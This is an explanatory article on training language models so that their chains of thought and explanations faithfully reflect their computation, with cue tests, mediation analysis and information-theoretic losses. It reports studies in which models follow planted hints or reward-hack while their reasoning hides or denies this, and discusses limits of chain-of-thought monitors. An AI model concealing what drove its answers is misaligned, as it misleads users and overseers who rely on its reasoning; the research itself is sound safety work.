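# Training language models so that their explanations match their computation

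## What a faithful explanation is and why ordinary training does not produce one

Large language models generate answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and they generate reasons for their answers in the same way. Many current models write a chain of thought (CoT), which is reasoning that comes before the final answer. A model can also write a post-hoc explanation of an answer it has already given. People read both kinds of text to check, for example, whether a suggested diagnosis rests on the patient's symptoms. The check works only if the text reflects what produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. Several research groups are now looking for a training objective (the loss that training minimizes or the reward it maximizes) that depends directly on how well a model's explanation matches its computation.

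A model's explanation can leave out what determined its answer. Suppose a model picks B on a multiple-choice question, but picks C when the prompt also says that it chose C in a previous conversation. The added line is a cue, meaning text in the prompt that points to an answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 openly available reasoning models, and the cue changed 650 answers. In about three in ten of those cases, a keyword search of the reasoning found no reference to the previous conversation, and a panel of three judge models did not find that the reasoning relied on it. A person reading such a response could not tell that the cue had decided the answer.

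### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of a faithful explanation, which is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation sounds to a person. In their example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful, a separate text generator learns from explanations people wrote. It gets better at producing what people write, but nothing in its training connects its output to the model whose decision it describes. A judge who reads such text next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake it for the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case in this setting.

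An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted content words look more convincing than highlighted punctuation, but the highlights don't show how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for a given model and kind of input, instead of treating faithfulness as pass or fail. Every explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a critic can always find some input that exposes a mismatch.

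The word "faithful" has two meanings, which much of the literature conflates. Reasoning is causally faithful if changing it would change the answer. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it names the factors that drove the answer. In the experiment above, the reasoning could be causally faithful throughout and still lack explanatory faithfulness. The cue might bias one step of the argument so that it leads to C, and correcting that step would bring back B, but the text would still not mention the cue. The reverse is also possible. A model whose answer was fixed from the start may accurately write that it followed the cue, even though deleting that sentence would not change the answer. Post-hoc explanations can be faithful only in the explanatory sense, because the answer comes before them.

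Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning that influences the answer can still be unfaithful, but in fewer ways. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, measure how often a chain of thought (CoT) records a decision to tailor the answer to a user's preference. They state that this does not test whether the CoT produced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a CoT can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt. A test that edits the reasoning and a test that looks for an admission can therefore give opposite results on the same text, and both can be correct because they measure different things.

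### What ordinary training scores

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually turn it into an assistant with some mix of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning uses example prompts $x$, each with a written response $y$, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that response more probable. The loss is the cross-entropy

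$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the $t$-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the response includes an explanation, the loss falls as that explanation becomes more probable. But somebody else wrote it, about their own way of reaching the answer or about a way that reads well. Whether the model being trained gets to the answer by that route appears nowhere in the formula.

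Preference training works from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a rater preferred ($y_w$) and one that the rater rejected ($y_l$). In the older approach, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, developers first train a separate reward model on such pairs and then train the language model against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reward model. The derivation starts from the goal of earning a high reward $r$ while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it was before this stage. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best model for that goal has a closed form,

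$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull toward the reference and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The chance that a rater prefers $y_w$ depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel and leave a loss that needs only the two models:

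$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. Everything this loss registers about quality comes from the rater's choice. A rater who compares two explanations sees the text and has no view of the computation, so the choice reflects plausibility.

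In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses and a reward scores them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, has the model write a group of responses to one prompt. Each response $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, often just 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and then an advantage relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

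Training makes the tokens of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with limits on how far one update can move the model. For example, suppose a question contains a cue pointing to C, and the checker also rewards C. If two of four responses end in C and two in B, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. One of the C responses states that it followed the cue, while the other presents an invented derivation. Both have an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the invented derivation as much as the honest statement.

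A developer could add a faithfulness score to any of these formulas. The difficulty is where the score would come from.

### Why there is no answer key

The right explanation depends on which model is answering, so a checker can't store it in advance as it could the answer to an arithmetic problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave the company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short tenure, while Sonnet's listed a low salary, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers then described a similar employee with longer tenure and more education, the two models gave different answers. Five other models all predicted the new answer correctly when they read the answering model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they read the other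 model's. An annotator who wrote a single "correct" explanation for the original employee would have misdescribed at least one of the two models.

Each training step also changes the model's parameters, so an explanation that was accurate when someone collected it may no longer describe the model a thousand steps later. Training on the explanation can itself make it out of date.

People also cannot judge directly whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. They also rule out grading an explanation against the correct answer to the task, because explanations should be as faithful when the model is wrong as when it is right. Lanham and colleagues name the lack of ground truth as a key limitation of their own measurements. Researchers can intervene, for instance by altering the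 reasoning or the input, and observe whether the answer and the explanation change together. Training signals for faithfulness have to come from such tests, and a model trained on one test can get better at it while failing others.

### How faithful explanations are without special training

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) provided the first widely cited evidence. The researchers put biasing features into prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers appeared in a pattern of positions. As Young recounts, the models' answers on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, followed the bias while the CoT gave other reasons.

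Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on ordinary questions, without a planted bias. They used eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. In one test they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the reasoning is probably post-hoc. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly grade-school science questions. How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, a chain of thought raised accuracy only from 42% to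 43%, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other task except algebra.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, presumably because the larger model could often get the answer without reasoning. These models are old and their chains are very short. The models in Young's study produce a median of roughly 800 to 3,800 tokens of reasoning, so we can infer little about them from the 2023 percentages, though researchers still use the same tests.

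Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the cue test to models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, they put six types of hint into questions from two standard knowledge benchmarks. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised these rates modestly and then stopped helping. Models that had learned in training to reward hack (earn reward through a flaw in how it is computed) by exploiting hints disclosed this in their CoT less than 2% of the time, as the GRPO arithmetic would lead one to expect. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models followed a hint while writing that they saw none in the question.

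Young's own survey repeats this design on a larger scale, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Text cues flipped 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those flips overall, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. The type of cue and the method of judging both mattered a great deal:

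| Cue | Flipped answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keyword search plus judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
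| An answer from unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the professor row, the keyword search counts a reference to the professor's opinion as an acknowledgment, while Sonnet judged whether the reasoning relied on that opinion. Most likely, nearly all of these chains mention the professor, and many then present the answer as the model's own conclusion. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on the definition, and the choice of definition changes the result by 43 percentage points. For the same reason, Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 does not show that the model improved on the earlier 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader criterion for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

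Young also found that keywords for the cue appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers, and interprets the gap as suppression. That seems too strong, because a final answer is usually a short summary that drops most of the reasoning, so it could omit the cue without any specific tendency to suppress it. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't see the cue mentioned.

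Cues can also reach a model from outside the user's message. Gema and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models a user's preference, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, as when an AI agent retrieves someone's emails. When the preference came through the tool, every model's CoT less often recorded the decision to tailor the answer. The share of cued answers that followed the preference with no such record was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool outputs. Prompting for disclosure is not a dependable substitute for training. The team instructed the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because disclosure got worse for preferences in the user's message.

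Cue tests have a further weakness, which is that newer models increasingly ignore the cues and so leave fewer flips to study. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure something else: whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models classification questions from seven datasets, covering topics such as heart disease, income and self-driving-car dilemmas. They paired each question with a counterfactual input, a real or generated case that differs slightly from the original, for 7,000 pairs in all. A simulator (a second model that predicts the first model's answers) saw the original question and answer and guessed the answer to the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

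$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

For GPT-5.2, accuracy averaged over five simulators rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or an NSG of 34.7%. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. It averaged 42.8% on the diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas.

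This is evidence that untreated explanations carry information about behavior, but less of that information is specific to the model than a third of the possible gain would suggest. Without an explanation, simulators too often guessed that the answer would change, and reading one cut that error by a third to a half. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer provided most of the benefit, with an NSG of 28 to 33%, compared with 30 to 36% for the model's own explanations.

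Mayne and colleagues also count an explanation as highly misleading when all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. Across the ten models they list, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve. The definition does not require the simulators to predict correctly without the explanation, so some of these cases may be hard to predict for other reasons.

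Ordinary training can evidently improve faithfulness as a side effect, which complicates the argument from the formulas. In the same study, Mayne and colleagues measured NSG at successive training stages of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released intermediate checkpoints. NSG rose through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning at both model sizes, and reached 34.3% at the end of the longest run, although none of these stages rewarded faithful explanations. Training may have this effect because it makes a model's answers more consistent and its explanations clearer. But NSG fell when the developers fine-tuned the same models further on instruction data without extended reasoning, so ordinary training can also undo the improvement.

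## Formal conditions for reasoning that carries the answer

To train a model for faithfulness, researchers have to write faithfulness as a formula whose value training can raise or lower. Most attempts start with three variables: the prompt $P$, the chain of thought $C$ and the answer $A$. The prompt can influence the answer through the chain of thought ($P \to C \to A$) or directly ($P \to A$). Researchers call the direct path a shortcut.

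Language models leave the shortcut open by default. A model first writes reasoning $c$ from the prompt $p$, and then an answer $a$ from both:

$$\pi_\theta(c, a \mid p) = \pi_\theta(c \mid p)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid p, c).$$

The prompt appears in both factors because the model may still need it after reasoning. If the reasoning ends "so the metal spoon heats fastest", the model still has to look up which letter stands for the metal spoon. But with access to the prompt, the model can also base its answer on a cue there, whatever its reasoning concludes.

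### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis separately measures the prompt's direct effect on the answer, which does not pass through the reasoning, and its indirect effect, which does. The standard definitions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) gives them as formulas. To measure the natural direct effect, an experimenter changes the cause (here, the prompt) but holds the intermediate variable (the reasoning) at the value it would have had without the change. To measure the natural indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the cause alone and gives the intermediate variable the value it would have had with the change.

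In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava apply these definitions to cues. Let $x$ be a prompt and $x_h$ the same prompt with a cue, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning the model writes for each, and let $f$ be the probability it then gives to the cued answer. The two effects are

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[f(x_h, c) - f(x, c)], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[f(x, c_h) - f(x, c)].$$

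To compute a cue's direct and indirect effects, researchers paste the reasoning from one prompt under the other. Suppose the cued answer has a probability of 10% with neither change, 30% with only the cue in the prompt, 50% with only the cue-influenced reasoning, and 90% with both. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40, but the total effect is 80, because the cue and the reasoning add another 20 points when they act together. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) explains that each natural direct effect adds up to the total when paired with the right natural indirect effect. Here, the 20-point direct effect pairs with the indirect effect measured with the cue left in the prompt, which is 60 points. The share of a cue's influence attributed to reasoning therefore depends on which indirect effect the researchers computed.

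Zaman and Srivastava estimated both effects for reasoning that did not acknowledge the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the reasoning passed on part of the cue's influence without mentioning it. The direct effect generally dominated when metadata stated the answer, while the indirect effect dominated when black squares marked it. In one larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata cue was negative, so the reasoning made the cued answer less likely. The judge model used to identify acknowledgments detected only 31% of those the researchers found by hand, so some of the reasoning classified as silent may have mentioned the cue.

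Pearl also defined a controlled direct effect, which is the change in the answer when the experimenter changes the prompt but keeps the reasoning fixed at one chosen text. Its size depends on the text chosen. Papers on faithful reasoning sometimes also report a "controlled indirect effect", but *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* states that no such effect exists. Those papers measure how often the answer changes when someone replaces the reasoning but keeps the question the same. This is an effect of the reasoning on the answer, and it does not measure how much of the prompt's influence went through the reasoning.

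### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, break the requirement into three conditions, two of which use information theory. The entropy $H(A)$ measures uncertainty about the answer: it is 1 bit for an even choice between two options and 0 for a certain answer. $H(A \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after someone reads the reasoning. The conditional mutual information

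$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C)$$

is how much further the uncertainty falls when that person reads the prompt too.

Reasoning is *sufficient* if $H(A \mid C)$ is low, so a reader could predict the answer from it. Vague or off-topic reasoning fails this condition. Reasoning is *complete* if $I(P; A \mid C)$ is near zero, so the reasoning already includes everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. Reasoning is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer.

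Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent. Some artificial models show how one property can hold without another. Suppose each question has the same two options, each option is correct for half of the questions, and each model's reasoning supports the correct one.

| How the model gets its answer | $H(A \mid C)$ | $I(P; A \mid C)$ | Does changing the reasoning change the answer? |
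|---|---|---|---|
| It follows its reasoning | 0 bits | 0 bits | Yes |
| It works out the correct option again from the prompt and disregards its reasoning | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |
| It picks at random | 1 bit | 0 bits | No |
| It follows its reasoning with probability 75% and otherwise gives the other option | 0.81 bits | 0 bits | Yes, usually |
| It follows its reasoning, but reverses the conclusion when the prompt contains a cue that the reasoning leaves out, as half of the prompts do | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |

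The random model's reasoning counts as complete only because there is nothing to explain about its answer. The reversing model needs its reasoning, but that reasoning leaves out part of how the model reaches its answer. The hardest pair to tell apart is the model that follows its reasoning and the one that works the answer out again from the prompt. They produce exactly the same transcripts, so no statistic computed from transcripts can separate them. Detecting a shortcut that always agrees with the reasoning requires editing the reasoning or blocking the model's access to the prompt.

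The independence has one exception. Reasoning that leaves no uncertainty about the model's answer is automatically complete, because $H(A \mid P, C)$ cannot be negative and so $I(P; A \mid C)$ cannot exceed $H(A \mid C)$. This implication fails in practice because Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with a separate reference model that reads the reasoning. If the reasoning argues persuasively for one answer but a cue makes the model give another, the reference model will be confident in the first. The reasoning then scores as sufficient even though the cue affected the answer without going through the reasoning.

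### Turning the conditions into losses

Exact completeness, $I(P; A \mid C) = 0$, means that the answer is independent of the prompt given the reasoning, $A \perp P \mid C$. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, build their definition of faithfulness around this condition, which they state for the process that generates the answer: $\pi_\theta(a \mid p, c) = \pi_\theta(a \mid c)$. If this equation must hold for every combination of prompt and reasoning, including ones the model would never produce by itself, it is stricter than independence in the transcripts. It then rules out the model that works out the answer again from the prompt, because that model's answer will still follow the prompt when the prompt is paired with reasoning for the wrong option.

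Nobody can compute mutual information exactly over all possible texts, so Wang and colleagues derive three bounds that lead to ordinary prediction losses.

The first concerns $I(C; A)$, how much the reasoning reveals about the answer. For any predictor $r$ that sees only the reasoning,

$$I(C; A) \geq H(A) + \mathbb{E}[\log r(a \mid c)].$$

By definition, the mutual information between the reasoning $C$ and the answer $A$ is $I(C;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid C)$. The average log loss of any predictor of $A$ from $C$ is at least $H(A \mid C)$, so subtracting that loss from $H(A)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better predictor gives a higher bound. The corresponding training loss trains the model to predict the answer from the reasoning alone, with the question removed from the prompt.

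The second bound has the same form but holds the prompt fixed:

$$I(C; A \mid P) \geq H(A \mid P) + \mathbb{E}[\log r(a \mid p, c)].$$

This can be useless on ordinary data, because if each prompt comes with only one answer, $H(A \mid P)$ and therefore $I(C; A \mid P)$ are zero, however heavily a model relies on its reasoning. Wang and colleagues therefore pair each prompt with a second chain of reasoning that leads to a different answer. If the two versions are equally common, $H(A \mid P)$ is 1 bit. The loss is the ordinary one for predicting the answer that the supplied reasoning supports. It averages at least 1 bit for a model that ignores the reasoning, but can fall to zero for a model that uses it.

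The third bound limits the shortcut from above:

$$I(P; A \mid C) \leq \mathbb{E}_{c,\,p,\,p'}\left[\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid c, p) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid c, p')\big)\right].$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are two prompts that could go with the same reasoning, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how different the resulting answer distributions are. If swapping the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed barely changes the answer distribution, little information can be passing directly from the prompt to the answer. Wang and colleagues add a misleading cue to the prompt, keep the reasoning, and train the model to give the original answer, rather than minimizing the divergence directly. If the model becomes certain of that answer under both prompts, the divergence is zero.

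The formulas justify only limited conclusions. The first two bounds concern the information in a dataset that another model wrote. Training cannot change how much information the dataset contains, but only makes the model better at using it. Whether the model then relies on reasoning it writes itself has to be tested. The third loss covers only the prompt changes that the developers thought of, which here means one kind of cue.

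The visible reasoning may also differ from the information a model uses when it answers. A transformer uses internal states at the positions of the reasoning tokens, and it computed those states with access to the prompt. Wang and colleagues prove that blocking the answer's direct access to the question removes the explicit shortcut from question to answer, but they note that information from the prompt can remain in these states. The answer may then be computed through the reasoning tokens' states and still depend on information that no reader could find in the text.

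A model trained to increase the information its reasoning carries about its answer can also do so trivially, by writing the answer into the reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose a reward based on $I(C; A \mid P)$ and acknowledge that in the limit it could lead the model to copy its output into the reasoning. They did not see this in their experiments, and they suggest that copying is unstable because the model has not fully settled on the output when it writes the reasoning.

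### A hidden cue, measured in bits

Even perfect mediation leaves out something a reader of the reasoning would want to know. For example, a question might have two options, X and Y, and a cue $K$ that points to X in half of the runs and to Y in the other half, with nothing else in the prompt varying. We can then compare two models whose final answer always matches the cue.

The copying model writes the same argument for X every time and then gives whichever option the cue names. Someone who reads the argument has no idea which answer will follow, so $H(A \mid C) = 1$ bit. Once they also see the cue, they know the answer for certain, so $H(A \mid K, C) = 0$. The difference is

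$$I(K; A \mid C) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

The whole influence of the cue bypasses the reasoning, and completeness fails as badly as it can with two options.

The arguing model writes a case for X when the cue names X and a case for Y when it names Y, never mentions the cue, and answers as its argument concludes. The argument settles the answer, so $H(A \mid C) = 0$, and seeing the cue as well adds nothing:

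$$I(K; A \mid C) = 0 - 0 = 0 \text{ bits}.$$

This reasoning is sufficient, complete and also necessary, since editing the argument would change the answer. It meets every condition that Jia and colleagues set. But the cue determines the answer as fully as in the copying model, with $I(K; A) = 1$ bit in both, and a person reading the argument would not learn that the cue existed.

The bit now enters at an earlier link, between the cue and the reasoning, because $I(K; C)$ is 1 bit for the arguing model and 0 for the copying model. A researcher who controls the cue and compares many runs could detect this, but a user with a single response could not, since each argument looks like an honest attempt at the question. Mediation shows that the answer came from the reasoning, but not why the model wrote that reasoning. A training objective for explanatory faithfulness therefore also needs a test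 of disclosure, which checks whether the text names the factors that shaped it.

Real models behave in both ways. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, stopped models after each reasoning step, asked for an answer, and tracked the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. They then looked at cases in which a cue had changed the answer. In two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (fine-tuned on its outputs), reasoning that never acknowledged the cue often raised the probability of the cued answer along the way, much as the arguing model's would. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, showed the opposite pattern on graduate-level science questions. Its probability for the cued answer started high and stayed roughly flat, even when the reasoning acknowledged the cue. A flat probability is weaker evidence that the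 reasoning had no influence than an edit to the reasoning could provide, because the reasoning might have been enough to produce the answer without the cue. Still, a reward for influence alone would favor the distilled models' reasoning, which left out the cue, over QwQ's reasoning that acknowledged it.

More refined measures of dependence have the same limit. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) identifies which earlier steps each new step needs as logical support, then splits the model's dependence on earlier steps into the part from those supports and the part from other steps. If a step draws 0.6 bits from its supports and 0.2 bits from other steps, a quarter of its dependence is unfaithful by this measure. The measure can expose a conclusion that rests on an earlier remark with no stated connection to it. But every term in the formula is conditioned on the prompt,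 so influence from the prompt does not count, and the arguing model would pass.

Anwar and colleagues reach a related conclusion about monitors, which are models that read reasoning to detect misbehavior. They prove that reasoning can help a monitor only if it shares information with the output, but that sharing information is not enough. For example, a chain of thought can determine how a program names its variables without indicating that the program cheats on its tests. The reasoning improves a monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y; C \mid P)}$, where $Y$ is the property the monitor looks for and the information is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the reasoning contains 0.02 nats of information about cheating, even an ideal monitor gains at most 20 percentage points over one that sees only the prompt. A real monitor may gain less because it misinterprets the reasoning or misjudges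 what counts as cheating.

### Optimizing for self-consistency

A test of disclosure has to compare an explanation with behavior on more than one input. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that training in general should work this way. Standard objectives score each response by itself. A model that agrees with whatever each user believes can look reasonable in every conversation, and the problem shows only when someone puts the conversations side by side. They propose adding a consistency function $\phi$ that scores several inputs and outputs together, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not:

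$$\max_\theta \; \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_n)\big]\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary training objective and $\lambda$ sets the weight on consistency.

For chain-of-thought faithfulness, the inputs include the original prompt and a counterfactual version that changes the factors described as decisive in the model's reasoning. The score $\phi$ is 0 if the reasoning accounts for how the two answers compare, and −1 otherwise. Developers can use $\phi$ as a reward in reinforcement learning, or sample many responses and fine-tune the model on the consistent ones.

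Training can fix a mismatch between a model's explanation and its behavior by changing either one. Suppose a model that screens job applications gives lower ratings to people with gaps in their employment, but writes that gaps play no role. In what Pres and colleagues call self-description, the model learns to write that gaps lower the rating. In self-alignment, training changes the behavior so that gaps no longer affect the rating. They expect each kind of training to help the other, since better-aligned models should be easier to explain and more explainable models easier to control.

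That expectation is plausible but untested in their paper, and the direction of the repair matters a great deal for faithfulness. $\phi$ gives the same score whether the explanation is changed to match the behavior or the behavior is changed to match the explanation, so if training can change both, it may make whichever change is easier. The model could also drift toward behavior that is simple to describe but worse at the task. Pres and colleagues mention updates that hold one side fixed. Finding out how an existing model makes decisions requires holding its behavior fixed, because otherwise training alters what the explanation is supposed to describe.

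Their main argument holds up well for scores that depend only on the text of one response, since these cannot distinguish an honest explanation from an invented one that reads equally well. Tests that edit the reasoning, add a cue or change the input avoid this problem by comparing at least two outputs. Jia and colleagues avoid it with a single response by using gradients to estimate how strongly the answer depends on the prompt and on the reasoning, but this requires access to the model's internals. They also answer the complaint that $\phi$ merely moves the difficulty elsewhere, arguing that language models can judge whether two responses are consistent because this is much easier than producing consistent responses. But Zaman and Srivastava's judge had only to decide whether a piece of reasoning acknowledged a cue, and just 36% of the acknowledgments it reported were real by the researchers'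 own annotations. A judge that finds smooth rationales convincing would also lead training to reward plausibility again.

The more serious objection is that a model can be consistent on every tested input and still misdescribe itself. A lending model might decide by postcode but explain its decisions by income. If income and postcode always change together in the test cases, the explanation predicts every decision and $\phi$ is always 0. Varying them separately would expose the error, but any finite set of tests leaves some other pair of factors that always change together. Pres and colleagues reply that deception becomes harder to sustain as the tests grow richer, which is true but doesn't fully answer the objection. They also concede that consistency in observable behavior and explanations "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty".

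Training on consistency can also go wrong in ways that the score does not measure. A model can avoid contradicting itself by being so cautious that it says very little. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues suggest training for helpfulness at the same time or keeping the model close to its starting point. Both methods would discourage empty answers, but a specific explanation could still be false. Pres and colleagues also cite work by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training amplified a model's tendency to agree with users.

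More tests on inputs and outputs cannot settle every case, because two different computations can give the same answer to every possible input. A model might multiply by 25 digit by digit, or multiply by 100 and divide by 4, and its answers would not show which. The framework can handle this if $\phi$ includes interventions inside the model. In activation patching, a researcher copies internal activity from one input into the processing of another. For example, they might copy activity from "Rome is the capital of" into the processing of "Paris is the capital of" and see whether the output changes from France to Italy. A model's account of its own processing then has to predict such changes. This can distinguish computations that give identical answers, but only if researchers have a patch that affects them differently.

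## Losses that tie the answer to the written reasoning

Several training methods base their losses on tests that edit a model's written reasoning. They show the model altered reasoning and train it to give whichever answer that reasoning supports. The two main ones are FRODO (2024) and CASE (2026). Wang and colleagues derive CASE's losses from bounds on mutual information.

### Ways to alter the reasoning

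Lanham and colleagues devised most of the tests in use. In one of their questions, 30% of a fictional population own a TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to work out what percentage of the population has at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. For the adding-mistakes test, another model changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, and the first model continued from there to 6%. Since 6% was not one of the options, it chose 4.67%.

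The early answering test cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and checks whether the model already gives its final answer. The score is the area over the curve showing how often it does. A three-sentence chain scores 0.5 if the model gives its final answer only from the second sentence on, and 0 if the answer never changes. For the 2023 model, average scores ranged from 0.02 on easy science questions to 0.44 on algebra problems.

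The filler-token test replaces the whole chain of thought with dots. Lanham and colleagues used it to test whether extra tokens help a model by giving it more room to compute, and found no gain in accuracy. Later papers instead count how often the answer changes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a single "..." because repeated dots give less reliable measurements.

Researchers disagree about how well these tests detect unfaithful reasoning. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava edit models in ways that reveal which of two explanations fits, then check which one a test scores higher. Wang and colleagues cite that study as showing that filler tokens and early answering are among the most reliable tests, and they use both to evaluate CASE. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares the tests with labels on individual chains. On logic questions,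 early answering agreed with the labels slightly less often than chance for two small open models (kappa of −0.11 and −0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Its kappa was 0.02 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding mistakes did better on three of the four models, but its kappa never exceeded 0.30. A high early-answering score for a dataset is therefore weak evidence that any particular chain is faithful.

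### FRODO

Paul, West and colleagues (2024) use two small models in *Making Reasoning Matter*. One writes the reasoning, and the other reads the question and the reasoning and gives the answer.

GPT-3 generated the training data by writing, for each question, reasoning that leads to the correct answer and counterfactual reasoning that leads to a different one. One question is whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without resting. The correct reasoning is that the distance is 7,670 km and the bird can fly at least 15,000 km, so the answer is yes. The counterfactual reasoning changes the distance to more than 15,000 km, which makes the answer no.

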